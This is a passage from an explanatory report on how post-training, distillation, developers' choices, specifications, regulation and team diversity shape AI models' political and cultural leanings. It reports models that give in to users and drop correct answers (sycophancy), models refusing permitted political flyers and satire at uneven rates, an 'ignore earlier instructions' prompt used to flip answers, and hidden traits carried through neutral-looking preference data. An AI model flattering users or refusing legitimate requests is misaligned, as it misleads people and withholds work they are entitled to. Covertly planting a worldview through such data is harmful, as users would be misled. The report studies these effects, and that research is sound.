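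A more serious problem is that the models partly learned option numbers instead of opinions. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, the effect of the corpus mostly reversed too. A model that had learned to choose low numbers would look Democratic if Democrats' answers tended to come first. Ordinary instruction-tuned models were also sensitive to the order, so this is a general weakness of multiple-choice tests. Still, the study is therefore better evidence of how training enlarges an imbalance than of what the models would say in conversation.

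Reasoning before answering reduced amplification. In a second version of the experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote a short justification for each group's answer, and the models learned to write one before choosing an option. Their agreement scores then stayed close to the proportions in the corpus, so a 60% majority in the data produced roughly a 60% majority in the answers. On the two paths ending in DPO, amplification fell below zero. The models still absorbed the skew in the corpus, so the minority view would be as underrepresented in their answers as in the data.

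### Undoing a preference

A developer who finds that a model leans too far one way might train it further on balanced data. Liu and colleagues tested this approach on 11 versions of Llama 3.1 whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning, on a corpus with between 40% and 60% Democratic answers, brought every model back to an even score, however extreme it was at the start. DPO was much less effective. After training on balanced data, the models stayed close to where they had been, and the most extreme ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers. This fits the formula, in which the starting probabilities always carry over. With perfectly balanced labels, the reward gap is zero, so the ideal solution is the starting model.

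Paths that included GRPO could fail altogether. GRPO learns from differences among the answers that the model samples. If a model gives the opposing answer 1% of the time, only about 8% of batches of eight will contain at least one ($1 - 0.99^8$). In the other batches, the answers all choose the same option and score about equally, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. When DPO came before GRPO, four of the 11 Llama versions, five of the 11 Qwen versions and eight of the 11 OLMo versions never reached an even score on any mixture. This path also had the least amplification, so a developer could choose it to protect minority opinions and then find it the hardest to correct if supervised fine-tuning had already tilted the model.

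Two models with the same score can also differ in how easily an instruction reverses their answers, which an audit that measures only the finished model's opinions would miss. The researchers added an instruction to disregard earlier instructions and choose the opposing group's answer. Among Llama models that were neutral after supervised fine-tuning, this reversed 33% of the answers that matched their preferred group. Among those with a clear preference at that point, it reversed 5% to 7%, even when later training had changed the preference.

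### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train a small model on a larger model's answers, a process called distillation. To test whether distillation also passes on opinions, Liu and colleagues paired versions of Llama 3.1 that favoured opposite groups. They had each version answer 5,000 questions from one of three tests, which covered common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. None of the questions asked for an opinion. They then trained three smaller models on these answers.

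The students' opinions shifted towards those of their teachers for every test, pair of groups and student model, but the shifts were small. On the trained questions, the teachers in each pair were on average 62.8 points apart in agreement score, while their students were 1.5 to 5.6 points apart, depending on the student model. In the main experiment, changing only the random seed typically moved scores by one to eight points, so the consistent direction is more convincing than the size of any one gap. It isn't clear how a mathematics answer carries a political leaning. Option numbers can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared on tests without them.

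Preference data can carry a hidden trait more strongly. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model, did so 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Yet the researchers found no example of this behaviour in the preference data, and only 11 examples (0.004%) involved a user correcting a fact.

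The tendency to give in to users came from the models that had written the answers. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues trained only on this half, the trained model's rate of giving in rose to 35%, and when they swapped the labels, it fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of answer-writing models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone had less than half the effect of DPO, which means that much of the trait comes from the contrast between the two models' answers.

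The experiment did not test religion or politics. If the same mechanism applies to them, a developer could shift a model's worldview just by pairing answers from a strong, secular model with answers from a weak, less secular one, even if every pair looked neutral. Removing examples about values, as *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* did, might not prevent this.

### When preference training changes values

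Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training usually did not change values, whereas Liu and colleagues found that it enlarged majorities. The results differ largely because the studies used different data. Every pair in Liu and colleagues' data set one group's opinion against the other's, so each label favored one side on a question of value. Bhatia and colleagues used UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, where most labels reflected preferences about style. Preference training changes values mainly when the paired answers differ in values, and the work on OLMo 3 suggests that this difference need not be visible in any single pair.

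An older study, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), fits this account. It compared nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at different stages of training. One of them, Starling, came with a public reward model. The researchers gave the reward model 554 questions from Reddit whose answer is a country, such as which country has the best flag, and had it score each possible country. It ranked the United States above 99.4% of other countries on average. Its ranking of the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll of Americans had a correlation of 0.93 with American opinion of them.

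The assistant trained with this reward model did not end up with the same ranking of countries. Its ranking stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral, including the base model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the reward model's opinions about countries can't carry over to the assistant if the subject doesn't come up in preference training. A biased reward model is therefore weaker evidence of bias in the finished assistant than it seems, at least on topics outside the training prompts.

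Post-training did change these models in other ways. On 245 survey questions, all the models moved closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Llama 2, for instance, began 2.5 points closer to Nigerians than to Americans and ended 3.5 points closer to Americans. There was no clear change relative to opinion in Germany, Australia and Brazil.

Post-training also improved the models' understanding of some varieties of English more than others. The researchers gave the models transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and asked them to work out the secret word. Before post-training, accuracy differed by only about one percentage point between the three varieties, largely because every model did badly. Afterwards, the gap was as wide as 17.1 points. In one Mistral model, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by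 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian.

Preference training added much less to these gaps, which is consistent with the later work on values. Supervised fine-tuning could also unintentionally improve a model's performance in more languages. Tülu 2's developers meant to use English data, but 13.1% of their examples were in other languages, and the model improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested. These models date from 2023, and because Ryan and colleagues could only compare released versions, they could not isolate the effect of any one dataset.

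A company can therefore achieve only a limited amount by changing its annotators alone. If the candidate answers all express the same values, training on even a representative pool's choices will mostly change the model's style. If the candidates differ in values, the annotators can choose between those values, but training with a low $\beta$ and one pooled reward model could still make nearly all of the model's answers reflect the majority's values.

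## How developers' decisions and rules set the default

A company's staff write the behaviour specification and choose the prompts and instructions that annotators see, the tests a model must pass and the requests it should refuse. These choices reflect the people in charge more directly than a corpus of billions of pages does, although law, cost and competition limit what they can choose.

### Designing for an imagined user

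Designers often treat themselves as typical users, a habit that the sociologist Madeleine Akrich named the "I-methodology" in 1995. Google, for example, reported in 2014 that when YouTube released an iPhone app for uploading videos, 5% to 10% of the videos arrived upside down. The developers, nearly all right-handed, had not considered that people usually turn a phone the other way when holding it in their left hand.

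An omission can be harder to notice than an upside-down video. If an assistant leaves faith out of its reply to a grieving user, a secular developer who reads the reply will probably see nothing wrong.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a default the assistant's "best guess", and making that guess requires some idea of who is asking. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's behaviour specification, acknowledges that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts". Users can override many of them, but only if they realise a different answer is available.

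Developers also decide which categories a system can use. *Gender Shades* tested face analysis programs that labeled every face male or female, and more training photographs would not have added a third category.

Tests have a similar effect, partly because cultural benchmarks leave out whole regions. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents another kind of test, which OpenAI published to measure how well its models follow its own specification. This is sensible to measure, but a model could pass every test and still suit only the users the specification's writers had in mind.

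### How 19 models describe political figures

If developers' choices matter, models from different developers should differ. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They gave each model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a political figure's name, rather than asking for opinions directly, because a model's answers to direct questions can change with the wording. The 3,991 figures all had Wikipedia entries in the six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish), and each model answered in whichever of these languages it supported.

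The researchers then opened a new conversation with the same model, told it that "someone" had written the description, and asked what the writer probably thought of the person described. The model had to choose one of five options, ranging from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude, for example, rated its own English description of Edward Snowden, who leaked American surveillance secrets, as neutral.

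To find patterns across thousands of people, the researchers had GPT-4 tag each figure's English Wikipedia summary with political positions, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it. They converted each model's ratings in each language to numbers from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each of the 61 tags. Most comparisons are relative, so a model "favours" environmentalists if it rates them higher than other models do, after adjusting for how high its ratings are in general.

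One dimension, running roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Google's Gemini was near the progressive end, and two Arabic-focused models, Jais and Silma, were at the conservative nationalist extreme.

Answers differed clearly depending on the language of the prompt. Answers in English, French and Spanish were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and environmentalism. Answers in Chinese were more favourable to supporters of China, and answers in Russian were more critical of the West.

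Buyl and colleagues found that Western models relatively favoured figures associated with minority groups, equality and human rights, while models from Arab countries rated the same figures less favourably. The contrast was sharpest when they compared models by both region and language. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

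Models from the same country also differed. In English, Gemini relatively favoured figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. In Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to advocates of sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was more favourable to figures associated with central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the Chinese market, whereas Alibaba wants to do well on international leaderboards. If so, the difference comes partly from which users each company has in mind.

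The tests date from late 2024, and companies have since replaced most of these models. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, Dolan (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Tijl De Bie, as saying that the effects may be relatively small in isolation but could matter given how widely people use these models.

### Does "differs by creator" mean "reflects the creator"?

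The study's title goes further than its evidence. Buyl and colleagues did not measure what anyone at the companies believed, and they say they did not aim to identify causes. Training text, language, law and company policy also differ from creator to creator.

The regional comparison doesn't hold language constant. Half of the results for the Arab models, Jais and Silma, came from Arabic prompts and half from English ones, while only about an eighth of the results for Western models came from Arabic prompts. Arabic prompts change the answers whatever the model's region, so part of the gap between regions comes from the prompt language. The Arab models were also much smaller than most of the Western ones, at 9 and 30 billion parameters, and a weaker model may simply write cruder descriptions.

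The same chatbot can answer a question differently depending on the language. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study by American university researchers, published in *Nature* in May 2026, that examined training text influenced by governments. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it answered that China is not generally considered one. In Chinese, it answered that this depends on how one defines democracy. The views of OpenAI's staff presumably don't explain this difference. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, so censorship meant for human readers may have been enough to affect the answers.

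The comparison of Gemini and Grok is much cleaner, because both companies work under American law, both models answered in English, and their training corpora probably overlapped heavily. The companies' own choices about filtering, annotation, post-training or written rules therefore probably explain much of the difference. Silma's developer built it by fine-tuning Gemma, an open model from Google, yet Silma ended up at the opposite end of the scale from Google's Gemini. Later training may have moved it there, although its size and the Arabic prompts could also explain some of the distance.

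De Bie told Dolan that the models' viewpoints are a fairly striking match for the views people commonly attribute to their creators. That seems right for Gemini and Grok, but the same analysis found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok and Meta's resembled Gemini, which few people would have predicted from the companies' reputations.

Even when a company causes a difference in its model's views, that difference may not reflect what its staff believe. For example, models picked up stances on immigration from WildChat and Alpaca as a side effect of instruction tuning. An engineer in Hangzhou who trains a model not to criticise the Communist Party may be obeying the law without sharing its aims. The evidence supports the claim that creators' decisions affect a model's worldview, but it is much weaker for the claim that the model shares their worldview.

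### Whom models will help to criticise

Comparing several models from one company is another useful check, because the company's leadership and legal position are the same for all of them. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) allows this comparison for a few companies. The board reviews Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. In March 2026, the board's researchers tested ten models from six companies, including one Meta model.

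The study covered five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place, the researchers chose a named leader, a high office, an institution and the government as a whole as targets. They sent each model seven kinds of request about each target, five times each, in English and from Australia, which produced 13,524 usable responses. Two requests asked for political criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two concerned violence. A program labelled each response as refusal or compliance, and its labels matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time.

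On average, the models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. These are the rates for eight of the ten models:

| Model | Company | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
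| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |

Neither the creator's country nor the company predicts these results. China's DeepSeek-R1 refused as many requests about restrictive places as two American models did, and fewer than Claude Sonnet 4. Google's two models differed by 30 points in how often they refused such requests. This gap seems more likely to be an unplanned side effect of training than a deliberate choice, because it is hard to believe that Google would take different positions on the Thai king for its expensive and cheap models.

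The Oversight Board says it cannot determine the cause. In its statistical model, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places, but the 95% confidence interval is wide (2.8 to 27), partly because the study covered only ten places.

Taiwan also fits the pattern badly. It has strong protections for free speech but the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. Taiwanese law can't be the reason, so the refusals may reflect how contentious a subject is in the models' training data, or a general caution about anything involving China.

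The models' stated reasons do little to explain their refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, and one of its replies cited a rule against targeting world leaders that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, which don't apply in Australia.

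The board concludes that models are extending repressive laws to users in free countries. This may be true, but the test doesn't show it directly, because the prompts didn't state that the user was in Australia. A request that begins "There is a protest in Thailand" could come from someone in Bangkok, who might go to prison for the flyer. Concern for such a user would also help to explain why most models refused flyers more often than limericks. When models answered that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of the responses mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments. Repeating the test with the user's location stated would help to distinguish concern for the user's safety from censorship.

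In contrast, the models refused requests for opinions at the same rate, 41%, for both groups of places, though individual models varied widely. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash usually declined to give an opinion, while Grok, Llama and the two DeepSeek models almost never did. A model that declines consistently, whichever country is involved, is probably following a policy, and the board also attributes this pattern to developers' choices. Gemini 3 Flash would write a flyer against any of the leaders but usually wouldn't say whether they had done a good job. Google may well have trained it to help users express their views without offering its own.

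When the models did give opinions, DeepSeek's stood out for favouring their creator's country. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's opinions about China's leaders and institutions were favourable, as were 84% of R1's 56. By comparison, R1 was favourable to Turkey's leaders and institutions only 2% of the time, and Grok was favourable to China's only 2% of the time. These samples are small, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

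### What the companies' specifications say

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish how they want their models to handle contested questions, and their aims are similar. OpenAI wants its models to avoid steering users with an agenda. Its specification makes objectivity the default and asks models to describe significant views fairly, giving more space to those with better evidence. Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a judge or civil servant who serves people on all sides. It asks Claude to give balanced information and not to volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Both documents warn against false balance where the evidence is clear.

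They differ more in how they present the model. The constitution allows Claude to acknowledge that it has a view while declining to share it. OpenAI puts more emphasis on who can change the default. Users can change the assistant's tone through the way they write, but only an explicit instruction can override objectivity, so that any change is visible. This protects users from an assistant that quietly adopts their politics, but a user who doesn't know to ask for something else gets the company's idea of an objective answer.

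Neither rule can settle which questions count as contested. Whether homosexuality is justifiable is actively disputed in some countries and hardly disputed in others. A developer who treats the question as contested will train the model to present both sides, and one who treats it as a settled matter of equal rights will train it to give an answer like Claude's 10. OpenAI writes that "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" on ethics and values. The rules also cover only questions that someone recognises as disputed. A user who mentions a loss hasn't asked about religion, so a rule requiring balance on controversial topics is unlikely to make the model mention faith.

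Most of the people who wrote the two documents are company staff. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people on its title page, with Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Anthropic also consulted outside experts, whose fields included law, psychology and philosophy according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. At OpenAI, dozens of people have written parts of the specification, any employee can propose changes, and staff from several departments approve them.

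OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) credit a public consultation with several improvements to the company's text in September 2025, including to the section on truth-seeking. An update on 18 August 2026 mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do. Its published summary mentions no change to the rules on political or moral questions.

Anthropic and OpenAI also write for different readers. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany points out that Anthropic addresses its document to Claude first, while OpenAI writes primarily for people, and he objects that Anthropic's approach marginalizes humans. Outsiders can more easily dispute a text written for people, but that helps only if the company listens to their objections.

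Models also don't reliably follow their specifications. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind its specification or accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. Claude Sonnet 4 treated political leaders unevenly, which is hard to reconcile with the even-handedness the 2026 constitution calls for, although the model is older than that document.

### Government rules on what models may say

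Companies write these documents under political pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its work on "political even-handedness" in November 2025, while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order requiring the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that developers should not build into them. Companies can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing documents such as their specifications and test results. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026.

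The order doesn't apply to models sold to anyone else. But training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a company that wants federal contracts may prefer to change the default for everybody. No published experiment shows whether the order has had this effect.

A newer American proposal could reach beyond government contracts. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a draft policy statement about companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the premise speculative and sees a more real problem in the refusals that the Oversight Board found. Buyl and colleagues are sceptical of any rule that demands neutrality, because whoever defines neutrality can abuse the term. They would rather governments require transparency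 and prevent a few companies from dominating the market.

China regulates generative AI services offered to its public, not just those the government buys. Since August 2023, its interim measures have required these services to uphold "core socialist values" and have banned content that endangers state power or national unity. A 2024 technical document set tests for these requirements. Developers must keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. They must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

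The second set of questions may help explain DeepSeek's results. If a model is not allowed to refuse every question about the Chinese system or to criticise it, its developer has a strong reason to train it to approve. The rules apply to services within China, but the Oversight Board's researchers ran the DeepSeek models on Google's cloud, mostly on servers in the United States, with the optional content filters off. The favourable answers therefore probably came from the models themselves, which anyone in the world can download.

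## Whether the make-up of the development team changes the model

Gemini and Grok describe political figures differently, probably because of decisions their developers made. But other people in the same jobs might have made the same decisions, since they would have faced the same customers, laws and test scores. Many critics of AI expect that different people would decide differently, and they recommend more diverse teams to reduce bias. There is much less evidence on whether team make-up matters than on the effects of data and filters, and a large experiment from 2020 had mixed results.

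### Who builds AI

AI companies rarely publish detailed figures on the people who build their leading models, so most statistics describe wider groups. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a database of people outside China who have produced AI research, datasets or models. In 2025 the database included 220,520 people in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Women made up 28% of those in the United States and 17.5% of those in Japan. Saudi Arabia had the highest share of the 21 countries compared, at 32%. In almost every country, the ratio of men to women has barely changed since 2010.

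Major models come from fewer places than researchers do. The same report lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the year's 95 notable models. These counts are based on where the developers work, not where they grew up.

Hiring figures are probably a closer guide to who works at AI companies. WomenTech Network, citing LinkedIn, reports that women made up 26% of people hired into AI roles in the United States in 2025, compared with 50% in other roles. Women made up 18% of those hired under the title "member of technical staff", which several leading AI companies give their engineers and researchers. People hired in a single year may differ from those already employed.

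Data on ethnicity mostly cover students. Stanford HAI found that Black, Hispanic and Native American students each made up a smaller share of 2024 graduates in AI software fields at American universities than of all graduates, at every degree level. Asian students made up a larger share, and White students made up a smaller share except among PhDs. According to Stanford HAI's earlier *AI Index Diversity Report*, 45% of new AI PhDs living in the United States in 2019 were White, 3.2% were Hispanic and 2.4% were African American.

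In 2024, 67% of those who earned AI software master's degrees in the United States were not US residents. An American company's engineers may therefore come from many countries and still share an American technical education. None of these figures covers religion or politics, which seem at least as relevant as gender to how a model answers questions about God or marriage.

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a Pew Research Center report, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts in the United States who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. They asked how well the designers of AI take the experiences and views of different groups into account. The table gives the share who answered at least somewhat well for each group.

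| Group | AI experts | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 75% | 42% |
| Women | 44% | 27% |
| White adults | 73% | 40% |
| Asian adults | 50% | 25% |
| Black adults | 27% | 19% |
| Hispanic adults | 25% | 17% |

The figures for the public are lower partly because about four in ten people were unsure. Among the experts, 50% of the men but only 27% of the women thought designers take women's views into account. Too few Black or Hispanic experts replied for Pew to report their answers separately.

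Asian students are heavily over-represented in AI degrees, yet only half the experts in the survey thought designers take Asian adults' views into account. The survey measures opinions about designers, which could be wrong, but if the experts are right, a group's presence in the field doesn't guarantee that designers consider its views.

### How a team could affect a model

One argument for diverse teams is that a member may notice a problem that colleagues miss. A Black expert told Pew's interviewers that they had asked an AI system for a picture of a Black family around a table and got a series of images in which everyone was biracial. A developer who knew few Black families might have seen nothing odd in the images.

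Developers' backgrounds could influence what a team tests, since a devout developer is probably more likely to check whether an assistant mentions faith. Developers may also know the people a product affects, and so know how those people would phrase a question or what would offend them. A person who sees a problem also needs the standing to object, and a junior tester who raises one the day before a launch may not get anything changed.

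In the opinion article *Empower Diversity in AI Development*, Werder, Cao, Ramesh and Park argue that developers with similar backgrounds make similar misjudgements and may build them into a system. They recommend that a team's composition mirror that of the people its system affects, and they warn against "diversity washing", meaning gestures that change nothing. Their argument is plausible, but they cite a *Forbes* article for the claim that diversity brings good outcomes. An online supplement does list earlier research.

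Building a team that mirrors its users is feasible for a hospital's scheduling software but hardly for a general chatbot. Suppose a religious minority makes up 1% of a chatbot's users. A team of 50 people drawn at random from those users would have a 61% chance of including nobody from that minority ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$).

### An experiment with 400 engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, compared the effects of biased data and biased programmers. They had about 400 machine learning engineers each write a program that used biographical details from a job application to predict a person's mathematics score on an international test of adult skills. Each program then predicted the scores of 20,000 people who were not in its training data, which produced 8.2 million predictions. These people had taken the test, so the researchers could compare the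 predictions with their real scores.

They randomly assigned the engineers to four main groups:

- The control group received biased training data, a sample that did not represent the population.
- Another group received data without this problem.
- A third group received the biased data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last group received the biased data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

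Within each group, the researchers also randomly varied the engineers' incentives to perform well.

A 2020 economics conference abstract, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, calls the biased sample a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at mathematics. If such a sample left out most high-scoring women, a program trained on it would tend to underrate women no matter who wrote the program.

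The researchers also audited the programs by giving them pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender. Any difference between the two predictions showed how much gender alone changed the result.

Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. However, about a third of the benefit of better data came from its effect on the programmers, who worked longer and responded more to incentives when their data was good. MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, summarises the experiment as showing that both data and programmers mattered. That is fair, but this part of the programmers' influence came from their effort, not their backgrounds or prejudices.

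Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased code. They also found no such evidence for engineers who showed little implicit bias on a psychological test about gender and careers.

The reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by making their errors less variable rather than by reducing bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias. But most who received it didn't follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. If bias had persisted only because nobody thought of it, the reminder should have helped more. In this task, knowing how to correct a bad sample seems to have mattered more than being aware of possible bias.

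These results are good evidence against the idea that women or members of minorities automatically write fairer programs, but weaker evidence that a team's make-up makes no difference. Only about 5% of the engineers, or roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference for them. About 80% of all the engineers took part in a university bootcamp. The engineers had an average of 1.2 years of work experience, though 31% had already worked as software engineers at well-known companies.

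The design also ruled out most of the ways a team might influence a model. The engineers worked alone on data that someone else had chosen. On a real team, they might have persuaded colleagues, delayed a launch, or asked where the sample came from and collected a better one.

The task had right answers too, so the results bear on unequal error rates and say little about one-sided defaults.

### Errors that men share

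Cowgill and colleagues did find that the engineers' prediction errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender. Two men were more likely to make similar errors, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman improved accuracy more than averaging those of two men.

VentureBeat first reported the study under a headline that blamed white men. It later changed the headline and text, saying it had misinterpreted the findings. The researchers had not found that white men, or men in general, wrote more biased programs, and only 28% of the engineers were white, while 52% were East Asian. The corrected article still concludes that diverse teams reduce the chance of "compounding biases", whereas the experiment supports a reduction in errors.

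The arithmetic shows why these differ. Let two programs have errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ with the same variance, $\sigma^2$, and a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average error is

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 + 2r\sigma^2}{4} = \frac{1+r}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

If $r$ is 1, the programs make the same errors and averaging them does not reduce the variance. To use two invented values, the variance falls to 0.8 of the original if $r$ is 0.6, and to 0.6 if $r$ is 0.2. A pair whose errors are less alike gains more from averaging, even if neither program is better than those in other pairs.

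Averaging does not remove an error that both programs make in the same direction. Suppose each program underestimates women's scores by five points on average, and its errors have a variance of 100. The mean squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy, is the square of the bias plus the variance.

| Predictions for women | Average bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program | −5 points | 100 | 125 |
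| Average of two, r = 0.6 | −5 points | 80 | 105 |
| Average of two, r = 0.2 | −5 points | 60 | 85 |

The less similar pair is clearly more accurate, but it still underrates women by five points. Averaging would reduce the bias only if the two programs' biases differed, for example if one underrated women and the other overrated them. That seems unlikely when both engineers have learned from the same skewed sample.

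The benefit doesn't depend on gender itself, either. Gender is an easy way to guess whose errors will differ, but a manager who measured the correlations between people's errors could also get the benefit by pairing two men whose errors differed.

It is also unclear how far the finding applies to language models. The researchers averaged the outputs of programs that individuals had written separately, whereas an AI company's staff usually argue over a single model before releasing it. Discussion might combine people's knowledge as averaging does, or the most senior person's opinion might prevail.

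### Attitudes and intentions

Demographics seem to predict little about an engineer's code, but attitudes might predict more. In *‘It wasn’t me’*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) recruited 263 programmers in the United States and randomly gave each one of two short texts. One text said that leading experts hold companies, governments and specialised teams responsible for bias, not individual programmers. The other said that programmers share the responsibility.

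The programmers then rated nine statements about their intentions, such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups", from 1 to 7. They also filled in a questionnaire on whether society should make groups more equal, and the researchers used the answers to split the programmers into two halves.

| Programmers' attitude | Told that bias is others' responsibility | Told that programmers share it |
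|---|---|---|
| Less in favour of group equality | 3.71 | 5.02 |
| More in favour of group equality | 5.61 | 5.70 |

Programmers who favoured equality intended to correct bias whichever text they read. The others were much more willing to correct it after reading that doing so was part of their job. Women favoured equality more than men did on average, but the effect of the text did not differ significantly by gender. The sample included only 59 women, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

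The study resembles the research on annotators, whose beliefs predicted their labels better than their race did. It suggests that a manager can make programmers more willing to address bias by making addressing it an explicit part of everyone's work, without changing who is on the team.

But the survey took about five minutes, and nobody wrote any code. A programmer who has just read that experts expect programmers to fight bias can easily guess the answer the researchers hope for. The questions about equality and intentions also overlap, so people who agree with one set will tend to agree with the other. The experiment by Cowgill and colleagues is a reason for caution, because reminding engineers about bias did little to reduce it, and most engineers who received technical advice ignored the advice.

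### What interviews can show

Interviews can reach parts of development that experiments leave out. For de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, 25 people described their work on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. One project translated sign language, another used facial recognition for a cosmetics company, and the others dealt with industrial equipment and education. The researchers sorted what people told them into six roles of diversity:

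- bringing in different perspectives that help to identify bias
- creating empathy for people the system might harm
- addressing systemic discrimination
- making decisions more inclusive
- combining kinds of expertise on complicated problems
- acting as a general safeguard, because more people check each other's assumptions.

These categories overlap a lot, and the specific cases are more informative. Working with a deaf colleague led one team to rethink its interaction design instead of adding accessibility as an afterthought. One participant said that having someone from the deaf community "completely changed the way we worked". Another described revising a dataset to include people with vitiligo and other visible skin conditions.

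Such accounts are decent evidence that background can affect a project. They show how a team member influenced a product step by step, which Cowgill and colleagues could not observe because their engineers worked alone. They don't show how often this happens, or what a team without a deaf member would have done. A participant remarked that without deaf people involved, the team would have spent "a lot of effort and money" trying to understand the problem. That implies another team might have reached a similar design more slowly and at greater expense, for example through research with deaf users.

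General statements from the interviews deserve less weight. Several participants thought that homogeneous teams build more biased systems, but the study included no homogeneous team for comparison, and 20 of the 25 participants were White. No participant reported conflict caused by diversity, although de Souza Santos and colleagues cite earlier research that found communication problems and more tension in diverse software teams. They also acknowledge that participants, who were not anonymous, may have given socially desirable answers.

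The published details also contain a discrepancy. The interviews reportedly lasted 23 to 42 minutes each, but the recordings total 4 hours and 49 minutes, which is enough for at most 12 interviews of that length.

A paper from August 2026 draws on the same four projects. de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola (2026), in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, looked for early warnings of bias that practitioners recognise. The name comes from "code smells", programmers' term for features such as duplicated code that often indicate a deeper design problem without proving one. They identified six:

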